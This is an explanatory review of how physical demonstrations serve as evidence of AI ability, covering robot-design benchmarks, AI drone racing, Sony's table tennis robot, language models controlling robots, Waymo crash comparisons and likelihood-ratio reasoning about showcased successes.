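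When GPT-5 wrote complete designs in one go, almost none were usable. Chen and colleagues therefore split the work between several copies of the model. One proposes ideas, one writes the design file, one places the robot in its surroundings and one criticises the result. The simulator tests each design and reports problems such as body parts colliding, and the model gets up to eight rounds to fix them. A design took about nine minutes and cost $0.73.

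With this help, 96% of the designs were valid, meaning they moved plausibly and didn't crash the simulator. A separate learning program then practised controlling each robot, and about 27% of the designs succeeded at their task. The success rate was 79% for pushing a button, 7% for opening drawers and zero for brushing a wall with a controlled force. Some of the failures may be due to the learning program, which used the same basic training for every robot. More designs might have succeeded with training suited to their shapes.

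Chen and colleagues then printed and assembled three designs that did well in simulation, and all three worked. One was a gripper with six fingers that curl sideways into spirals to enclose small objects. Even if they had chosen the three at random from the designs that succeeded in simulation, the share of those designs that work when built could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. They chose strong designs for tasks in which the robot has a large base with room for motors, so the share among all the successful designs is probably lower than among designs like these.

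Other designs that worked in simulation couldn't be built. Some had cables that passed through the robot's body, which the simulator allowed. Others needed motors far more powerful for their size than any that exist. RoboBuilder avoids much of this by requiring agents to use real parts and rejecting any wiring that doesn't reach its plug.

### Objects that look right and don't work

RoboBuilder specifies what an agent's machine has to do. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only an object's name and picture, so the agent has to work that out for itself. It then uses software tools to find or create parts, put them in place, and specify the joints, materials and order of assembly. The 200 objects range from toys and furniture to a 3D printer. Nobody built the designs, so every score comes from calculations, simulations and the judgement of other AI models.

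Liu and colleagues tested 30 systems and scored each design from 0 to 100 on 12 measures. The scores on four of these measures show which parts of the task are difficult.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.5-27B (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts don't collide | 95.9 | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| All working parts present | 45.3 | 44.9 | 28.8 |
| Joints move correctly | 41.7 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
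| Object can do its job in simulation | 19.2 | 22.1 | 10.5 |

Opus 5's score of 22.1 was the highest of any system on the last measure. The leading models can therefore produce a solid-looking wheelchair, but they often leave out a part or join the wheels in a way that stops them from turning properly, faults that a test of appearance alone would have missed.

Much of the difficulty seems to be working out what an object needs. Listing the object's functions and attributes in the prompt raised the score for doing its job by 12 points on average. Letting the models revise their designs over three rounds improved scores by only about 2%. Repeated simulation helped far more in RoboBuilder, where the feedback was different. LMBuild's reports cover problems such as collisions, loose parts and faulty joints, whereas a RoboBuilder agent sees its robot attempt the job and get stuck at a particular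 step.

### When agents get stuck

Engineers often learn most by trying something to see what happens. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems do this. The benchmark has 51 block structures for an agent to build with a simulated robot arm. The agent is given the blocks' final positions but has to discover how to get them there, and it can practise over several attempts.

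One task is to build a T from three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres from the middle of the bottom cube, directly above its edge, and the slightest nudge will tip the upper cube off. If the agent turns the bottom cube by 45°, its corners reach 2.8 centimetres from the middle, far enough to support both upper cubes.

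GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash solved most of the easy tasks but few of the hard ones. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe where Opus 4.6 went wrong in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. In three attempts at the T, it never turned the bottom cube. After its first upper cube slid off, it wrote in its notes that the two upper cubes might steady each other, and planned to place them more precisely. In another task, two cubes had to end up stacked in mid-air. The solution is to stack them on the ground and then lift both with the gripper. Opus 4.6 guessed that an invisible platform might hold them, although its first attempt had already shown there was none.

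Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the models always took the action they expected to solve the task immediately and hardly ever experimented to learn more. The evidence is weaker than the examples suggest, because each model ran only once per task, three attempts leave little room to experiment, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. By November, Opus 5.5 was requesting useful measurements of bricks and boards, but only because the researchers had assigned it to correct a simulator.

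Agents in RoboBuilder showed some of the same tendency to stick with a failing approach. In runs that never passed, they changed the robot's basic concept in under 5% of steps, and typically went through 33 simulations without any improvement. The agents that wrote research papers for Kirgis and colleagues also tended to add caveats when they should have started again.

More exploration would not necessarily help agents. Opus 5.5 tried the fewest ideas and passed with its first one in 57% of its runs, while Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas and passed the fewest tasks. Because agents stop exploring once they pass, these figures can't show whether extra exploration helps an agent that is stuck. Nehme and colleagues tested a set-up that made agents compare several concepts at the start and switch to an untried mechanism whenever progress stopped. Agents passed 23 of the 40 level-3 tasks with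 this set-up and 19 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

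## Robots and driverless cars in the physical world

A machine that races, plays table tennis, clears a kitchen or drives a taxi has to see what is happening and react in time, unlike the robots in RoboBuilder, which had no sensors. Sport is the easiest place to compare machines with people on these skills, for the same reasons that chess and Go were obvious early tests.

### Drone racing

Drone racers steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. The first AI system to beat champions at this was Swift, from the University of Zurich. It won 15 of 25 races against three of them in 2022, and the team published the results in 2023. If Swift and the champions had been equally good, Swift would have won at least 15 races about 21% of the time, so the record shows that it could compete with them but not that it was better. The races took place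 in a controlled laboratory setting, according to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*.

In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology entered its drone in an independently run competition in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (2026) describes an indoor track with 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, and a manoeuvre in which the drone flew through an upper gate and dived straight back through a lower one. The organisers banned external positioning systems, so each AI drone had to determine its position using its own sensors. The Delft drone had one camera and a device that measures acceleration and rotation. It flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former world champions, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

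The drone used one program to estimate its position from the camera image and a neural network to turn that estimate into motor commands. The network learned to fly by making millions of attempts in a simplified simulator without images. The drone had some advantages over a human pilot, who has only video sent over a radio link. It sent commands 500 times a second and had motion readings as well as video.

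The Delft team also won the head-to-head event against human pilots by winning three knockout rounds. A drone with an even chance in each round would do that one time in eight. The team's drone came third when four AI drones flew together, because it had no way of avoiding the others.

The human world champion, MinChan Kim, won the next contest, in January 2026, beating a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final. The team had earlier set the fastest AI lap, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was 4–4 when the AI drone hit a gate in the last race and couldn't recover. Kim had often let it take the lead, flown cleanly and waited for it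 to crash. A researcher on the losing team said that their drone, unlike Kim, could not recover after a fall, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could also disrupt its flight. In a race between four AI drones the same day, only one completed the course cleanly.

A 5–4 result doesn't show who is better. Results from the two years suggest that AI can fly a clear course about as fast as the best human pilots, but people cope better when something goes wrong.

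### Table tennis

A table tennis robot faces an opponent who is trying to make it miss. In 2024, Google DeepMind's robot won 13 of 29 matches against people of mixed ability, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. The researchers had changed the rules because the robot couldn't serve.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, is much stronger. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained for more than ten years and practised about 20 hours a week. It lost both of its matches against professionals. In December, Ace won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

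Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports the results of matches against eight more professionals between February and April 2026. Each match was the best of three games.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% in February, 100% in March | no |
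| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | no |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | no |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | no |

Ace won most or all of its matches against each of these four women, but its record was mixed against the four men, none of whom had ever ranked higher than 99th. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, guessed that Ace would rank in the top ten among women but around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Her guess about the men looks generous, given that Ace lost to Ono.

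Half of these opponents played in internal tests without outside umpires. Sony says all the matches followed official competition rules, yet its table includes several games that ended 11–10. The international rules require a two-point lead to win, so either these matches used a variant or the recorded scores are wrong. Either way, the overall results would hardly change, because most of Ace's wins weren't that close.

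Ace sees far more than its opponents do. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports that nine cameras surround the court. Sony has cut the time Ace takes to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, while a person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. Hirano said she couldn't predict where the ball would go because the robot moves early, stops and then hits. She added that it never became discouraged or nervous in a way she could exploit.

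Familiarity might reduce that advantage. All eight professionals started with no experience of playing Ace, and Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read* mentions an elite player who beat it and had noticed that it struggled with balls that had no spin. This resembles the weakness that let an amateur beat KataGo, although Sony can retrain Ace between matches. However, Shiomi did no better in her second session than in her first. A month of daily practice against an unchanged version of Ace would be a better test.

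Most of the improvement since 2025 came from retraining. Sony used a larger neural network and added shots from earlier matches to the training data. Those shots also helped Sony correct the simulator's physics. In the first version, many serves that worked in simulation failed on the real robot. Sony then trained serves with varied ball tosses instead of one perfect toss, and far fewer failed. It also made the robot's base more than 4 kg lighter and fitted stronger motors. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals, but it can't match their heaviest spin.

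AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) calls Ace the first robot to beat elite human players in a competitive physical sport. That claim may not hold if drone racing counts as such a sport, because the Delft drone beat champion pilots in the same month.

Humanoid robots have also started to play table tennis, but so far mostly against each other. Twelve teams entered a tournament in Beijing in August 2026, all using the same robot body. The organisers estimated that a robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, choose a shot and swing, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (2026). At the opening ceremony, a humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. It had no cameras of its own and relied on ten around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).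 The rally was an exhibition, so it doesn't show who would win a match.

### Language models at the controls

Ace and the racing drones each do one thing. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others could operate robots. The robots, nearly all simulated, included a four-legged machine, a humanoid and an arm. The results depended as much on how the researchers connected a model to a robot as on the model itself.

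| Control method | What the model does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | chooses each small movement or motor force | one model kept the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't get it to stand up |
| Writing a program | writes Python code that runs the robot | several models kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Training a controller | designs the rewards and training for a new controller, then uses it | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview did best |
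| Supervising a controller | gives simple commands to a controller that already works | the best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position even once. The newer models were better at keeping it upright if it started on its feet.

For the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. Balancing a robot directly takes about 83 actions a second, but the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Pausing the simulator shows what a model could do if it ran faster, but a real robot would have fallen over before the second command arrived.

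The arm was less demanding because it was bolted down, and the researchers didn't pause its simulation. Its tasks were simple kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the objects' coordinates. Each model made 200 attempts and completely succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of them. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 10%. Newer models often reached the right object and sometimes grasped it before they failed.

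These low scores partly reflect the set-up, so they don't show how much general ability the models have to move things. Nobody measured how well people would do if they had to steer an arm by sending seven numbers at a time, and they might be terrible at it too. Small changes to the set-up also helped a lot. When the researchers gave the models a cursor that reported which object it was pointing at and how far away the object was, Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

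Models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a program trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models kept interfering with movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overruled MolmoAct too often. The strongest models did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a fair number of its attempts. Each model made only 36 attempts on those tasks, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

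Even when a ready-made controller handled the walking, models often lost track of where they were, though they could find their way to a table marked with a large X. A compass was the most reliable aid. One task required models to plan a whole route in advance from a map, without a camera. Mythos Preview learned an easy L-shaped course after one practice run, but neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a harder course, even after twenty practice runs.

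The few trials on a real four-legged robot went wrong in similar ways. No model completed a loop of an office corridor, usually because the robot missed a turning or went back the way it had come. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin but classed it as safely off to the left, and the robot walked into it and dragged it a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot at speed towards the target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

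The tests ended before the current models came out, and scores had been rising fast. On a composite of most of the tasks, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview scored 0.389 less than a year later. In Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 likewise quickly wrote programs for a real robot dog but controlled it too clumsily to fetch the ball.

### Household chores and Moravec's paradox

Simulated kitchens are far tidier than real ones. MolmoAct's developers reported a success rate of 86.6% in 2025 on the set of simulated tasks that Berman and colleagues later used. For real household tasks, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a success rate of 12% from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field. The two rates come from different robots and different jobs, so the gap between them doesn't show how much worse one robot performs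 outside the simulator. Margondai and colleagues compare the 12% with a human score of 100%, which they assumed without measurement because people do such chores routinely. That assumption seems reasonable for loading a dishwasher.

Small changes to a task can make a system like MolmoAct fail. Its success rate fell to zero on the three new tasks, even though they used the same simulated scenes as the familiar ones.

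In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they are enormously complicated. Abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent, but it may be much simpler. We therefore tend to misjudge which tasks will be difficult for a machine.

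The 2026 results support part of this paradox. A model can help to settle a famous conjecture but can't reliably put a plate on a stove. However, the paradox also implies that fast, precise movement should be hard for machines, and Ace returns balls from Olympic medallists. Variety now looks like a bigger obstacle than movement itself. Ace and the racing drones each have a narrow job with a clear score, in surroundings regular enough to simulate millions of times. A kitchen has none of these advantages. Every kitchen is different, and a robot working in one has to deal with wet glasses, sticky drawers and pets.

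A simpler possible explanation than evolution is missing data. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable written record of how people use their hands. If missing data is the main cause, household robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it. The results don't settle whether it is, but they suggest that better motor skills alone would not be enough, because the models with a ready-made walking controller still got lost.

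### Driverless cars: counting crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities without a human driver. Its cars have driven far enough for researchers to count their crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. These trips aren't repeated runs on a chosen course, so the comparison is observational and depends on finding human drivers who face similar conditions.

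Waymo's own researchers published the most detailed comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. They matched the human figures in several steps:

1. They took police-reported crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, and left out motorways, which Waymo's passenger service didn't yet use.
2. They weighted the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive. The cars spend much of their time in busy city centres, where people crash more often per mile.
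3. They compared like with like, by severity and across 11 types of crash, such as collisions at junctions or with pedestrians.

For each group, the result is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile).

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer with other vehicles at junctions. No type of crash was significantly more common. Waymo has kept updating the overall figures on its website, and in September 2025, after 127 million miles, it reported roughly 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 90% fewer with a serious one.

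Waymo did the analysis itself, which is an obvious reason for caution. Outsiders can check the crashes, which Waymo has to report to the US government, but the mileage in each area comes from the company. Waymo staff also co-wrote a study with the insurer Swiss Re that instead counted claims against the driver's insurance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large relative to people driving recent cars that had safety aids such as automatic braking.

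Another objection concerns crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo has to disclose even minor crashes, so its researchers adjusted the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. This multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. If the adjusted figures show 80% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, the unadjusted ones would show 71% fewer. The adjustment makes Waymo's result look better, but its injury crash rate is still well below the human rate without it.

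The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because those drivers are on its roads. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a comparison with other careful, sober drivers, over whom Waymo's advantage must be smaller. The results also cover only the places where Waymo chose to operate, mostly in good weather. They don't apply to motorways, where Waymo began taking passengers in November 2025.

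Crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Because the cars in a fleet all run the same software, they can all make the same mistake at the same time, which human drivers are unlikely to do.

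### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths matter most and are the hardest to compare, because they are so rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel. They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

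(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the cars are safer, we need this chance to be no more than 5%. Setting it to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05)/r = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million, so it matters which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

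Over 127 million miles, drivers with the national death rate would be involved in about 1.4 deaths on average, so even a record of no deaths would have proved little. The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo because it includes motorways and country roads.

Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing driverless cars with human drivers on them takes far fewer miles. If human drivers had 20 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, 15 million driverless miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars have them no more often. The evidence is therefore already strong for injuries but not for deaths. This calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an older version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

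## Whether a working object is stronger evidence than a score

A working object is better evidence of an ability than a score only if a system without that ability would be less likely to produce the object than to get the score. Many people find a working machine more convincing than an exam result, because a score can come from memory, lenient marking or badly chosen questions. But some of the objects described so far came from programs with no general ability, and people did much of the work on others.

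### What the physical world adds

A physical test doesn't depend on convincing a judge, who can be fooled. In the Turing test, a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* mentions a version in which the judges picked the AI 73% of the time. Benchmark answers can also leak, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, but knowing in advance that a robot must cross a gap doesn't make the robot able to cross it.

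A working object shows that its design is sound, but not whether the AI system worked out the design or copied it from memory. A system that has read thousands of descriptions of gearboxes can copy a design that works, and the copy will work too.

A machine also tests several abilities at once. In an invented example, a machine works only if its designer gets five separate things right, such as the gearing and the power supply. If a capable designer gets each one right 90% of the time and a weak designer 50%, the capable designer's machine works 59% of the time and the weak designer's 3%. A test of just one of the five would distinguish them much less clearly, because the capable designer would be less than twice as likely to pass.

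Five written tests could distinguish the two designers just as well, as long as the results were independent. But they couldn't catch problems that nobody had thought to write a question about. The first simulator that Nehme and colleagues used for RoboBuilder, for example, didn't model joints that peel apart slowly, and none of the 15 designs that passed in it crossed a real course.

### What an object leaves open

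A program can design an excellent object without having general ability. The program that designed NASA's evolved antenna could only arrange bent wire, yet it beat a professional contractor at this job. Its success is strong evidence that evolutionary search can design antennas, but almost no evidence that the program could design anything else.

People may also supply the goal, choose the winner or do the physical work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found that the closest thing to a furniture-assembling robot was a machine at Berkeley that positions the planks of a simple shelf. A person drove all the screws, and the last plank had handles made for the robot. Sometimes a person controls the robot. 1X advertised its humanoid Neo as ready for consumers, but someone standing to one side was steering it, according to the University of Georgia's *Robots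 pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*.

Building things is slow, so samples are small. If 7 out of 10 machines work, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 35% to 93%. If a system gets 700 out of 1,000 exam questions right, the interval is about 67% to 73%. The exam result is much more precise, but the exam may not measure the right ability.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because a good design can fail if someone assembles it badly. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that assembly errors and small differences between the real and simulated obstacles caused some of RoboBuilder's failures.

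### The likelihood ratio

The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(result | the system has the ability) / P(result | it lacks the ability).

To update a belief, we multiply the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × ratio.

The figures in this example are invented. We initially think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system can design simple machines, or odds of 1 to 9. The system then passes a written engineering test that 90% of capable systems and 30% of incapable ones would pass. Capable systems are three times as likely to pass, so the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

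Engineers then build the first machine that the system designs, and it works. A capable system's design would work 60% of the time and an incapable system's 3% of the time, so this result is 20 times as likely if the system is capable. The odds that it is capable rise to 60 to 9, a probability of 87%. Without the written test, the working machine would have raised our estimate from 10% to 69%.

We can multiply the ratios only if the two results are independent once we know whether the system has the ability. If the system passed the test by memorising a textbook and then copied its machine from the same textbook, we would be counting some of the evidence twice.

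The 3% is the most important figure and the hardest to know. If an incapable system's design would work 10% of the time, the ratio falls from 20 to 6, and the estimate after both results falls from 87% to 67%. Jo and Wilson (2025) similarly argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a benchmark score is an inference, because treating it as evidence of ability assumes a theory of what that ability is. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. Writing down a likelihood ratio at least lets other people see and dispute those assumptions.

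### Showing the one that worked

Suppose the engineers built 50 of the system's designs and publicly showed one that worked. A capable system would almost certainly produce at least one working machine. An incapable one would do so with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, so the ratio is only 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

| Machines built before showing one that works | Ratio | A 10% estimate rises to | A 25% estimate rises to |
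|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 69% | 87% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 44% | 70% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 30% | 56% |
| 50 | 1.3 | 12% | 30% |

Once about 13 machines have been tried, the one on show is no stronger evidence than the written test. The public would see the same machine however many had been tried.

These figures assume we know only that at least one machine worked. If we learned that exactly one of the 50 had worked, our estimate should fall to almost zero, because a capable system would have produced about 30 working machines. So it matters a great deal whether developers publish their failures.

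It also matters who selects the design. If the AI system tries 50 designs in a simulator and submits one that works when built, the selection was part of the system's work. The ratio should then compare capable and incapable systems that both have the simulator. If engineers build all 50 and pick the best one in bench tests, the selection came from physical testing rather than from the system.

Poor assembly weakens the evidence from a failure but not from a success. If careless builders ruin 30% of machines, whoever designed them, a capable system's designs work 42% of the time and an incapable system's 2.1%, so the ratio for a success is still 20. One failure would lower a 25% estimate that the system is capable to 12% with perfect builders, but only to about 16% with the careless ones.

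### Evidence for which claim?

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so the same object can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. The capable system in the example is 20 times as likely as the incapable one to produce a working machine. A designer whose machines work 60% of the time is only twice as likely to produce one as a designer whose machines work 30% of the time. A single success is therefore much stronger evidence of whether a system can do something than of how often it will.

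*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through a similar case from safety testing. One model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 tries and another once in 2,000. A single harmful output in 520 tries is only 1.54 times as likely with the worse model as with the better one. The paper warns against comparing this ratio with the ratio for whether a model has a capability at all, because the two ratios are for different questions.

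Evidence doesn't have to be physical to have a high ratio. A system without mathematical ability would almost never produce a valid proof of an open conjecture, so a proof that Lean accepts can have a much higher ratio than a robot that rolls down a ramp. The written test's ratio of 3 would fall to nearly 1 if its questions leaked and incapable systems could pass from memory.

### Coffee, a model car and a robot Olympics

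Several people have proposed physical tests of general ability. The best known is the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to create a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version in which the robot has to make coffee in a random kitchen.

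The test is useful because the kitchen is random. An engineer could program a robot to make coffee in one house, just as a developer could train a model on known exam questions. Twenty kitchens the developer had never seen would work like a private question set and test whether the robot could find the coffee and use unfamiliar machines.

A robot at the University of Edinburgh can do part of Wozniak's test. The university's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes an arm with seven joints that follows spoken instructions and makes coffee in a busy kitchen. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* adds that it finds a mug by working out how to open unfamiliar kinds of drawers. This is evidence that the robot can adapt, but it can't walk into a house, as Wozniak's test requires.

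To count as general AI in the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system has to pass several tests of language, knowledge and programming, and assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car. It gets suitable robotic hands and instructions written for people. This is nearly the reverse of RoboBuilder, where agents designed the machines and people assembled them. A pass would be good evidence of dexterity and of the ability to follow a long plan, but not of design ability, since the kit's makers designed the model.

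Metaculus accepts a single demonstration, so a developer could practise on the same kit for a year, fail 49 times and publish the fiftieth attempt. Rivière and Denain set a harder condition for assembling IKEA furniture: the robot must not have trained on the model it builds. The result must also be sturdy, and the robot can take no more than four times as long as an average person. In February 2026 they put this task at the "early research stage", their lowest category.

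The roboticist Benjie Holson published a larger set of tests in September 2025, the "Humanoid Olympic Games", which range from tasks like opening a door with a round knob to ones like buttoning and hanging up a shirt. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his tests within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Rivière and Denain report that robots from one company, Physical Intelligence, succeeded about 52% of the time on average across the tasks the company tried. Its robot could unlock a door with a key, but it lined the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that particular lock. Holson was too pessimistic about how soon a robot would manage these tasks once, but a robot that succeeds about half the time is a long way from being useful at home.

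### Brooks's two jobs

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay that predates ChatGPT, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to replace the Turing test with whole jobs. He describes a robot that cares for an elderly man at home and a software agent that plans services such as hospital wards.

The care robot would live with the man for ten or twenty years as he became frailer. It would have to recognise his visitors, tell a used tissue on the floor from a sock, follow his speech as he lost words and help him out of bed without hurting him. It would also have to make ethical decisions, such as weighing his privacy against his health if he wet the bed and asked it not to tell his children. A robot that did all this well would show a much wider range of abilities than one that made coffee.

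Brooks's planner has no body, and its task is to design a hospital's dialysis ward, where machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. It would have to arrange the beds, staff and emergency routes, and account for things nobody had mentioned, such as bored visitors and patients stuck in traffic. It would also have to explain its choices to the hospital and to insurers. Brooks asks us to imagine that nobody has ever designed a dialysis ward, so the planner can't learn from thousands of examples.

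He offers no simple measure of success for either job. He argues that we could learn how good the systems were only by challenging and evaluating them over many years. That is probably true of human carers and planners too, but developers replace their AI models every few months, so the tests are nearly useless for judging current AI. People designing the first dialysis ward would make mistakes, so a fair test would compare the AI planner's ward with a good human team's first attempt rather than with a perfect ward.

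### Judging systems by how fast they learn

Chollet would object to all of these tests if they measured only final performance. A robot that makes coffee after a million practice runs has shown less of what he calls intelligence than one that makes it after watching someone twice. Moravec's paradox supports his caution, since people are bad at judging which tasks are hard for machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and propose replacing artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills.

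The argument begins with the claim that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at the things we needed to survive, and we don't notice the many things we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player by human standards but poor compared with a computer. A fixed list of human skills is therefore a strange target for AI. Testing every possible skill would also never end, because there is no limit to their number. Researchers could instead measure a single quantity, how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

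Goldfeder and colleagues also expect an AI system that concentrates on one kind of problem to beat one that spreads limited computing power over many, so they would use different systems to fold proteins and to fold laundry. Some robot results fit this, such as MolmoAct doing better at familiar kitchen tasks without a language model supervising it. But GPT-6 Astra has solved Erdős problems and designed working robots, so a general model can be strong in very different fields.

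Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reject the claim that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that, given enough time, memory and data, a human brain could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because the first is about what a brain could do in principle and the second is about what it can do in a lifetime.

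A more practical difficulty is deciding what "fast" means. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish within hours, but it played millions of practice games to do so, so it was fast only if speed is measured in time rather than experience. Chollet's definition handles this better because it accounts for experience. It also matters who does the adapting. When Sony's engineers retrain their table tennis robot between matches, they are partly responsible for how quickly it adapts. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

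Physical tests can measure learning as well as final performance. In Rivière and Denain's cooking test, a robot that can already make a few simple dishes must learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. For example, a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese should quickly learn to make carbonara. No robot had tried this test by February 2026.

### What a convincing demonstration would report

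Most demonstrations show that a system succeeded, but they seldom show how often a less capable system would have succeeded with the same help. That rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and developers could estimate it by giving an older model, a simple search program and a few people the same parts, simulator and assistance.

Developers should also state in advance what claim they are testing and how many attempts they will make, then report the result of every attempt.

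The report should describe everything people did, including any steering by remote control. To find out whether a failure came from the design or the assembly, the same builders could make a second machine already known to work, without being told which design is which. If that machine fails too, the assembly is probably the cause.

Readers also need to know how much the system practised and whether the test used new objects and places. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill transfers to a new setting unless someone has shown it. They also found that many robot videos are short, heavily edited or sped up, so continuous footage at normal speed would help.

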